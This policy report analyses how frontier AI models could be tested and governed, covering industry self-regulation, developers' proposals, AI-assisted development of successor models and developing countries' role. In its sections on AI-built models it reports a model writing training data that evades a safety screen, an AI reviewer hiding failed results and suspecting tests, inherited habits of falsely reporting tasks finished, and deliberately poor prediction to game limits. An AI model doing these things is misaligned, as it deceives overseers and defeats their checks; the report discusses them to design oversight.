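The missing oversight matters because FINRA gets much of its power from the state. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms it punishes. Members fund FINRA through fees, some of which rise with their revenue or trading. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

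A brokerage that resigns its membership to avoid a fine loses the right to deal with the public. Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, Larch's developer could refuse to pay a fine, resign its membership and release the model the next day. Other members could criticise it and perhaps sue for breach of contract. Membership would be worth keeping only if governments, insurers or large customers insisted on it.

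The authority could also have trouble using strong powers if it had them. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot use such a power unsupervised. Competition law is another obstacle. Three competitors that jointly decided when a fourth could release its model would invite a lawsuit, whereas FINRA has some protection because the SEC supervises it.

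The comparison is also weaker because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can punish one without risking its budget. If three developers split a $90 million budget equally, the departure of one would remove a third of it. FINRA also mostly judges past conduct from trading records, whereas a frontier testing body would have to predict, within about 30 days, what a new model might do for millions of users.

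A self-regulator can miss what lies outside its jurisdiction, even with full legal backing. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority over. A body that tested only models submitted for release would have the same problem with models that a developer uses internally.

FINRA remains a reasonable model for collecting money and hiring experts. It is a better precedent for Hassabis's original plan, which included federal oversight, than for the version the three companies are now building.

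### Microsoft: compulsory government tests

Microsoft has gone further than OpenAI. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models "at the true frontier" before release. Developers would still run their own tests, and qualified third parties would assess them independently, with more outside scrutiny as the risks grow. Governments would set the safety standards. They could draw on existing industry practice but would keep authority over important decisions.

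Test results would help determine which models may proceed and with what safeguards. Microsoft wants legislators to create the necessary powers before a crisis. A government could first demand more information or tests, then attach conditions to deployment and, if necessary, restrict access to computing power. Microsoft in effect accepts that the state can stop a release, although the paper's executive summary does not specify what result would justify doing so.

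Microsoft's international proposals are unusually practical. It wants compatible test specifications, shared qualifications for evaluators and joint exercises, so that governments can recognise each other's assessments when their requirements and methods are equivalent. This is close to the mutual recognition that would spare Larch's developer thirty separate tests.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it earns much of its money from selling computing services and software, while the compulsory tests would fall mainly on the few companies that build the most capable models. But it also proposes that providers of computing power verify their customers' identities and watch for misuse, which would impose costs on Microsoft itself. It has signed an agreement with CAISI and joined the Paris declaration. The paper is too recent for anyone to judge whether Microsoft will act on it when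 a bill threatens one of its products.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta and xAI have mostly joined schemes set up by others, and only some of those. xAI has an agreement with CAISI and signed part of the EU's code of practice, whereas Meta refused to sign the code and still had no agreement with CAISI in late June. Neither joined the Paris declaration. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but his support does not amount to an offer to let anyone hold back xAI's models.

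Meta and xAI both signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as several layers of auditing and controls and stressed the need for public confidence. The administration has considered giving the commitment legal force. For now, the two companies have promised to be audited but have not accepted that an auditor can stop them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards a self-regulation standard but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

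These promises now have deadlines. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, signatories must have internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026. A month later, they must also have internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. Nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

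The leading Chinese developers have published little about an international standard. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and that December seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge that includes safety testing. None signed the Paris declaration. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann 2026), an international report on AI safety research, but in a personal capacity. Chinese developers already accept that their own government can refuse to register a public chatbot, but that is little evidence of whether they would give foreign testers access, or whether Beijing would let them.

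| Developer | Outside testing | Publishing results | Letting someone else stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes, as a legal duty | Yes, as a legal duty | Yes, the government, for four kinds of risk |
| **Google DeepMind** | Yes, voluntary at first | Encouraged | Yes, in the US market, once the tests prove reliable |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Wants evaluators to disclose their methods | Not in its June 2026 federal plan |
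| **Microsoft** | Yes, by governments, as a legal duty | Wants governments to share comparable evidence | Yes, through graduated legal powers |
| **Meta and xAI** | Independent audits, under a voluntary pledge | Safety policies, under the Seoul commitments | No public offer |
| **Chinese developers** | Required at home | No common position | Only the Chinese regulator |

### Principles from Buckingham Palace

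The newest joint promise is also the vaguest. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation devoted to transatlantic dialogue, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in September. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), calls them a framework for a "human-centred approach". LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. They promise to build AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and to keep it under human control.

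The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They carry no penalties, and a company could sign them and still refuse outside testers. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that critics could later quote the promises back at the companies. This would help critics, but only a little, because a breach of "safe by design" is much harder to show than a breach of a published threshold.

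The wording is so general that companies with very different views of the risks could sign it. Nvidia signed, although in September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called other developers' warnings of catastrophe "irresponsible" and unscientific.

### How well did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are a better test because outsiders can count how many signatories complied. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, including its thresholds for intolerable risk, by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

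METR found twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, so 60% of signatories had met the most basic promise, which was to publish a policy. METR also records what these policies contain, including conditions for halting deployment or development and when the company will run evaluations. The count doesn't measure whether companies follow their policies.

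In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French safety organisation, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from the others on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most policies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, although thresholds were central to the companies' promises in Seoul. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than those commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, but it does show how little a company could do and still claim to have kept it.

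Disputes over individual releases are harder to settle. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full safety information at the time. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Nobody had the authority to decide, and the wording made the question harder because companies had agreed to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks "if at all". A company that involved no outsiders could therefore comply by saying so.

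Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about the companies' plans and help third parties measure the risks. California and the EU have since made parts of the commitments compulsory, which has probably advanced them more than another round of voluntary pledges would have.

### Whose interests would a standard serve?

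Critics suspect that the largest companies want a standard to protect their position. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

A fixed cost is a greater burden on small companies. A limited audit at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, would cost 0.12% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 12% for one with $5 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the smaller company as long as its research spending stayed below $1 billion. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities only if their models fell below the frontier, so a small company with a frontier model would face the same tests as Google. Even with a reduced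 fee, a 30-day delay could hurt a start-up whose only product is waiting for approval.

The proposals would also impose costs on the companies behind them. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, would lose far more from a blocked flagship model than from an ordinary audit. This makes the simplest version of the self-interest charge unconvincing, but a company can still benefit overall from a costly rule if its competitors lose more.

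A second suspicion is that companies want to forestall stricter laws, several of which have been proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would set minimum rules for the whole country. If the Standards Authority is already running when legislators take up these proposals, its founders could tell them that the problem is in hand. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough and recently asked Congress for a separate AI regulator.

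This charge fits some companies better than others. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and opposes letting a federal law override them unless that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. According to The Information's sources, the three companies behind the Standards Authority also wanted federal oversight at first. Whether they still do will become clear when Congress considers a bill that would put their new body under a public regulator.

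Payment raises the most practical difficulty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises in its title the question of who chooses the watchdogs. If Larch's developer picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator knows it could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. Government involvement doesn't entirely remove the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

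Defenders of industry involvement reply that few others have the expertise. Developers know how to bring out a model's abilities, and they see new kinds of failure first. They can also act faster than ISO or Congress. Industry money may also be steadier than the small budget of a public body such as CAISI, whose scientists evaluate models from companies that can offer them far higher salaries.

These are good reasons to let companies pay for testing and advise on methods, but not to let them choose their testers or decide what counts as a pass. A law could require every frontier developer to pay a fee in proportion to its revenue, and a public body could use the money to assign evaluators. Larch's developer would then fund its own test without knowing who would run it, and could not cut the budget after a bad result. Developers could comment on a draft test, but only officials or independent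 experts would approve the final version. Anthropic's and Microsoft's proposals could accommodate this arrangement with little change, because both would give a government the final decision. The Standards Authority would need a statute before it could work this way.

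## How should a standard treat models built with the help of earlier AI?

Earlier models will have helped build nearly every model that testers receive. A standard could ignore this and judge each model only by what it does in tests. This is sensible for hacking ability, since a break-in does the same damage whoever wrote the training code. It works less well for hidden flaws, and it works badly if the model has already helped build most of its replacement by the time the testers report.

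### What "help" covers

Suppose that the developer of Larch, the invented model, had an earlier model called Alder. In the shallowest form of help, Alder writes the code that prepares Larch's training data and runs its training, and engineers review it. Most mistakes show up quickly because they cause a crash, but a few don't, such as a filter that throws away the wrong documents.

Alder can also produce training data, such as worked solutions to maths problems or sample conversations in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request. Larch learns by imitating these examples, so it can pick up Alder's habits as well as its knowledge.

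Alder influences Larch more deeply when it grades Larch's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. People can't grade millions of attempts, so Alder does it, and Larch learns to do what Alder rewards. If Alder gives higher scores to confident answers, Larch may sound confident even when it is wrong.

Alder can also design experiments, proposing which training methods to compare and which results to follow up. The researchers still decide, but they choose from Alder's list and may never hear about an option it left out. At the highest level of automation, Alder plans, runs and interprets long series of experiments, and people read a summary. Recursive self-improvement happens when each new model does this for the next with little or no human involvement.

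A company needn't adopt these forms in order. It might let Alder grade every answer in training while engineers still write the important code themselves. A standard would therefore do better to require separate information about each form than a single overall score for AI help.

### How far it has gone

In late November, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that developers now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up their work. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports the letter's figures from two companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

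These two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is a valuation, so it would halve if the company valued the same usage at half the rate. Anthropic's is a share of the work and depends on what counts as "leading" it. A standard would have to define one measure before anyone could compare the companies.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training computation, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the effects of the different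 causes add together, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The estimated speed-up is highly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to less clearly defined work. Still, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

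Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked for that evidence, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying it could speed up other developers. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make its work hard to verify. A standard that depended on such figures would need a regulator with a legal right to see the evidence behind them.

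AISI's directors called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, according to the passages of their letter that the prime minister read to Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also believed, with the same uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

### The model is already at work

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks between its 24-hour review and its announcement. In that time a model can write code for its successor, produce its training data and grade its answers. A test timed to the launch may protect customers, but it can't undo that work or prevent harm inside the company, where a model may have access to training code, large amounts of computing power and monitoring systems that customers don't interact with.

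A failed test would also cast doubt on work the model had already done. Suppose testers discover that Larch sabotages safety research. The developer cancels the launch, but Larch has spent six weeks working on the next model. Without a record of what Larch did there, the developer must either trust all of that work or go back to the last version Larch had no part in. A record would let the developer isolate Larch's contributions, much as batch numbers let food companies recall only the affected products.

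### Flaws that pass to the next model

An earlier model's faults can reach its successor through the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes an extreme case that Anthropic tested. Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. It let Claude practise against the screen, and Claude succeeded after enough attempts.

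Claude was following instructions, had many tries and was working on a small model, so the result doesn't show that models do this unasked or that it would work on a frontier model. But it does undermine the assumption that a developer can show AI-written data is safe by screening it. Someone also has to test the model trained on the data, and to know which data to suspect if that model misbehaves.

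Unintended bad habits are probably a more common danger than sabotage. If Alder tends to report a task as finished when it isn't, its sample reports may teach Larch to do the same, and Larch may then give its own successor high marks for such reports. Comparing a new model with its predecessor, which is the cheapest way to assess it, would miss the fault because both models have it.

Repeated testing over several generations should help, but only if the tests differ. Suppose each generation's test has a 50% chance of catching an inherited flaw. With three independent tests, the flaw gets through all of them 12.5% of the time. If all three generations take the same test, with the same blind spot each time, the flaw still gets through 50% of the time.

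### When the earlier model also sets the test

That blind spot is most likely to persist when the earlier model writes or grades the tests. Language models already grade many safety evaluations, because human grading is too slow and expensive. If Alder supplied Larch's training data, graded its answers during training and now grades its safety test, a fault that Alder fails to detect can pass through all three stages. Larch may also score unusually well, because it has learned to give answers that Alder scores highly.

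AISI's letter shows how unreliable an AI reviewer can be. As Faisal reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour, it missed them in 51%, perhaps because the reasoning contained excuses that it accepted. AISI also found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested, so its reviews in everyday work could be worse.

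The obvious remedy is a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 19% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 3.6% of violations (0.19 × 0.19). Using a second copy of the same model might leave the figure close to 19%. A model from another company is a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text and make some of the same errors.

A standard could require testers to measure this overlap. They would give both reviewers the same 200 transcripts with known violations and count how many both miss. If each reviewer misses 38 and their errors are independent, both should miss about seven of the same transcripts. If both miss 30 of the same transcripts, the second reviewer adds little, and the testers need a different model or more people. This test covers only known violations, so human experts should also read a random sample of the transcripts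 that both reviewers passed.

### Six weeks in a shrinking cycle

Faster development makes all these problems harder, because testing takes up a growing share of the time between models. A thorough test might take six weeks, for example, including expert attacks on the safeguards and trials with volunteers.

| Time to develop a model | Share taken by a six-week test | Share taken by a two-week test |
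|---|---|---|
| Six months | 23% | 8% |
| Three months | 46% | 15% |
| Two months | 69% | 23% |
| One month | 138% | 46% |

If the developer starts on the next model when it hands Larch over for testing, then with a two-month cycle the next model is more than two-thirds finished when the results arrive. With a one-month cycle it is already complete, and the testers are reporting on a model the company may no longer use.

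Anthropic's Mythos models have come out two to three months apart. Development takes longer than these gaps suggest, because a company works on several models at once. This overlap also means that a company can use a model to help develop its successor well before the model is released.

Cutting the test to two weeks would restore the 23% share, but the test would provide weaker evidence. If testers can run 100 long, independent tasks a week, six weeks with no harmful results give a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of harm, while two such weeks give 1.5%. More computing power would let testers run more tasks in parallel, but it wouldn't help much with a trial in which novices have to learn laboratory work.

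Testing could instead start earlier, with a short automated test at set checkpoints during training and another before staff start using the model. This would let the developer stop before it had built much on a bad model. But early checkpoints understate what the finished model can do, and a developer could pick checkpoints with favorable results unless the standard fixed them, for example at every doubling of training computation.

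Continuous monitoring covers the time between checkpoints. The prime minister suggested to Parliament that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to Byrne, and Anthropic already hosts some. Monitoring can catch behaviour that an earlier review missed, as it did with Mythos Preview. But it detects harm only after it has begun, and it doesn't set a point at which someone must decide whether to continue.

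A sensible standard would require a short test before internal use, monitoring from then on, and the full six-week test before release. A large jump in the short test's scores should trigger the full test early. The standard would also need a rule for results that arrive late. If Larch fails after its successor is two-thirds built, the failure should count against the successor until the developer shows that the successor doesn't have the same fault.

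### What the existing texts require

None of the laws, codes or declarations discussed so far sets a separate test for models built with the help of earlier AI. Most address the subject indirectly, through what a model could do for AI research or how a company uses it internally.

METR found that company safety policies cover automated AI research as a danger and set thresholds for it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, sets its highest threshold at a model that could do research better than human scientists, or one that helps sustain, for several months, a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

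*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold with two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

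By the company's own figures, whether AI has doubled the speed of its research could depend on rounding. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to settle whether the company is above or below a threshold of exactly two. It would be safer to start the extra precautions at a lower figure, such as 1.5, while the true number is still disputed.

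All these thresholds concern what AI does for research. None would treat Larch differently because Alder had graded the whole of its training.

The EU comes closer, with a code of practice that asks signatories to explain in the Model Report how they developed the model, including its training data, and how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An official with the reports on both Alder and Larch could work out much of Larch's history. But the report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model used only inside the company may not have one. The code also calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points during development. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data towards the 10^25 threshold, so a developer can't avoid the rules by having Alder generate the data.

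California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that takes two months to build a model could finish one, use it to build the next and retire it between two summaries. The Paris declaration commits developers to being able to shut down models in training or internal use, but doesn't require them to say which models did the training.

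AISI's October 2026 proposals concern the development process. They followed the prime minister's September promise to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage them. It wants to work out better technical practices and controls with developers, without imposing requirements, and these could later feed into formal standards. Development is the right stage to look at. A voluntary start may get more companies to take part, but it gives no one outside a company the power to require these practices.

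### Keeping a record of which models helped

The easiest addition to these texts would be a record of the earlier AI models used to build each new one. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that US companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). For Larch, the record could list every model that wrote code or data, graded answers or ran experiments, along with its version, its approximate share of the work and who checked that work.

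Before they began, testers would use the record to choose a grader that had no part in training Larch and to see which of Alder's known faults to look for. If someone found a new fault in Alder a year later, the developer could use the record to find every model that had learned from Alder. Much of this information should already be in the developer's logs. The developer could give a regulator the details in confidence, so competitors wouldn't learn its training methods.

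The record would always be incomplete, because text from the open internet includes the output of many models and nobody can trace it all. A developer could also leave out an embarrassing entry, so auditors would have to compare the record with a sample of the logs.

A yes-or-no label for "AI-built" models would cover every frontier model, because practically all of them now have AI-written code behind them. This is the main objection to a separate category, and Lorica likewise asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A standard can instead grade the amount of human oversight, which still varies a great deal. Car makers already use a six-level scale of driving automation, based largely on how much the human driver still has to do. A simple version for AI development might look like this.

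| Human oversight | What people do with the earlier model's work | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | Check each piece before it goes into the new model | Record only |
| **Sampled** | Check a random share and measure the errors | An unrelated grader for safety tests |
| **Plans only** | Approve the plan for each experiment and see the results | An outside test before internal use |
| **Summaries only** | Read the earlier model's account afterwards | No further training until an outside body agrees |

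The developer would report a level for each form of help. If engineers checked all of Alder's code but only a sample of its grading, the stricter requirement would apply to the grading.

Companies could claim more oversight than they exercise. If agents submit 20,000 changes a day to 200 engineers, each engineer has 100 to review, which leaves less than five minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Many approvals would be a formality. An auditor could test for this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the engineers catch. A company whose engineers caught one in ten would lose its claim to full oversight, even if they had signed off on every change.

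### Testing before internal use, with an independent grader

Several civil-society groups want requirements to begin before release. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society call for an independent authority. Developers would have to show this authority that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, "including for internal deployment". Auditors, not companies, would decide what to test and could publish their findings independently.

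Such a rule would work better if it took effect only when Larch gets permission to change code, data or grades that another model will depend on, or gets access to the company's real systems. Until then, staff could study it in a sealed environment. Training a model already involves running it, and a ban on any use before a test would stop engineers from finding out whether the training had worked.

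Developers will object that the delay comes when the model is most valuable to them, and that outsiders would see their methods months before a competitor could. The rule is meant to cause that delay. A short test need not hold Larch up for long, but it should last longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review. The second concern is serious, and testing on the company's premises would reduce it.

Independent graders raise a confidentiality problem. The most capable alternative to Alder probably belongs to a competitor, and few companies would send a competitor transcripts from an unreleased model. A public institute could run graders from several developers on its own computers and return only the results. It would need the developers' permission or legal authority, and enough money to run the graders.

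### Limits on each capability step

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would apply whether people or Alder had done the development work, so there would be no need to settle what counts as AI-built.

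The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token, assigns a probability to every possible one. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring it takes little compute and needs no grader, and the result changes smoothly as models improve. A rule might, for example, allow a developer to reduce perplexity from 8 to 7.6 before it has to show that its safeguards are adequate for the next step.

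Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

These objections are strong. A developer could lower the score by training on text like the test passage, or keep it high by making the model predict badly on purpose. Trial-and-error training could also make Larch a far better hacker while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary text. A company near the limit would shift effort to that training, where AI graders such as Alder have the most influence. The limit could therefore increase the kind of help that is hardest to check. Human ability is also a poor reference point on this measure, because language models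 surpassed people at predicting the next token years ago.

A standard could also apply a step limit to measures closer to real danger than perplexity, such as the length of cyber task a model can complete, and require a review when any of them rose too far. AISI's results show how much such scores depend on the token budget, so the rule would have to fix several budgets in advance. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, but a developer could still make large gains in a field that nobody was measuring.

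### Limiting recursive self-improvement itself

Some groups consider all of this too slow. AI Safety Connect and its partners want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) supports a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for companies to limit the practice immediately, until researchers have made it safe.

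Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a milder restriction, which White describes as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that would keep people involved in AI development. Developers could continue the practice as long as people can still oversee it, whereas the civil-society groups want developers to demonstrate safety first.

AISI's letter makes the best argument for some kind of limit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If so, letting such systems build their successors unsupervised means relying on safety methods that nobody has reliably shown to work on systems that powerful.

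The argument against limiting AI help in building models is that AI help also speeds up safety research and medicine, and that a company or country that stops using it may fall behind one that doesn't. A narrow limit would partly address this, because Alder could still search for bugs in Larch or design drugs while people kept control of training. Competition is harder to deal with because the United States has rejected international controls on AI, and no group of countries without it could hold back most of the leading developers.

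A limit also needs a definition that inspectors can apply. "Little or no human involvement" is too vague, and a cap on the speed-up would raise the same dispute over measurement as Anthropic's threshold. Inspectors could more easily check a rule that bars a model from producing training data or grades for its successor until the model's own full test is over. If the successor depended on that work from the start, a two-month cycle with a six-week test would lengthen to about three and a half months. The rule would limit the speed of development without anyone having to measure it, and shorter or better tests would reduce the delay.

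Evaluators inside a company could check compliance from access logs, which record when each model began work on which project. Other governments would have to trust those evaluators or find another way to see what a data centre is doing. Brakel wants countries to invest now in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between China and the United States. Until that hardware exists, inspectors could enforce a limit only in countries that let them in.

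## What say do developing countries have?

Developing countries now have a place in most of the forums that discuss frontier AI, and a vote in some of them. Few have the staff, computing power and access to models needed to run tests themselves. Their people will still use frontier models, and AI agents can attack their banks as easily as banks in richer countries.

There is no single list of developing countries, so counts differ. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts Kenya and Singapore as the two Global South members of NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes. "Global South" is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singapore is richer per person than the UK, so by income Kenya is the only developing country in the network.

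### Who has a seat

In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's AI principles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members (61%) had taken part in none of them, while seven countries had taken part in all. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. The count of seven means little, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which excluded all other countries by design.

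The biggest change since then came in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member and first met in Geneva in July 2026. If the advisory body repeated its count and included the Dialogue, it would find no country left out entirely, but that would show only that every country may attend a meeting.

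| Body or text | Who belongs | From Africa | What members can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NAAIMES** | Nine countries and the EU | Kenya | Design joint tests and write guidance |
| **ISO/IEC committee on AI** | More than 35 national bodies prepared for its April 2026 meeting | Open to any national standards body | Cast one vote each on standards |
| **G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | South Africa, and the Union for its 55 members | Block a text, since decisions need consensus |
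| **UN scientific panel** | 40 individuals | Seats balanced by region | Assess evidence, without making rules |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN members | All 54 African members | Discuss, without making rules |
| **September Call** | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Kenya and South Africa | Sign a text others drafted |
| **Paris declaration** | Nine governments on the Dutch list | Sierra Leone | Sign, and help build the common framework |

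Africa has one or two places in each of the smaller groups. No Latin American country belongs to NAAIMES or appears on the Call's launch list or the Dutch list for Paris. India is also missing from all three, although it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit and announced its own safety institute in January 2025.

### A vote, and the means to use it

Developing countries have the most say where they have a vote, as in the UN General Assembly. They make up most of its members, so they can outvote the United States, which has the most frontier developers. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. But the panel can't require anyone to test a model.

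A vote on the ISO/IEC committee is more useful because the committee writes standards that can be written into laws and contracts. If 36 countries vote on a full standard, 24 must approve it, and ten votes against are enough to stop it. A bloc of African, Asian and Latin American standards bodies could therefore reject a text. Shaping a text is harder because a country has to find the money to send experts to meeting after meeting.

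Each G20 member has a veto in principle, but the host controls the invitations. In November 2025 President Trump said he would not invite South Africa, the group's only African country, to the 2026 summit in Miami. If he keeps to that, the African Union will be Africa's only representative at the last leaders' meeting before Britain takes over the presidency with its Manchester Compact.

Even a secure vote is of limited use to a government that cannot check what it is voting on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage frontier AI risks. Most had done fairly well at setting up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Appointing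 an AI envoy is much quicker than training a team that can tell whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it ran out of tokens.

### Kenya's institute, and what others are building

Kenya got its seat in NAAIMES through diplomacy. According to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, the first such post in Africa. Thigo was already on the UN advisory body, one of six Africans among its 39 members. That November, Kenya became a founding member of the network. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Thigo said at the network's first meeting that it would help "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". He has since argued that Africa "cannot afford to be an observer in this transformation".

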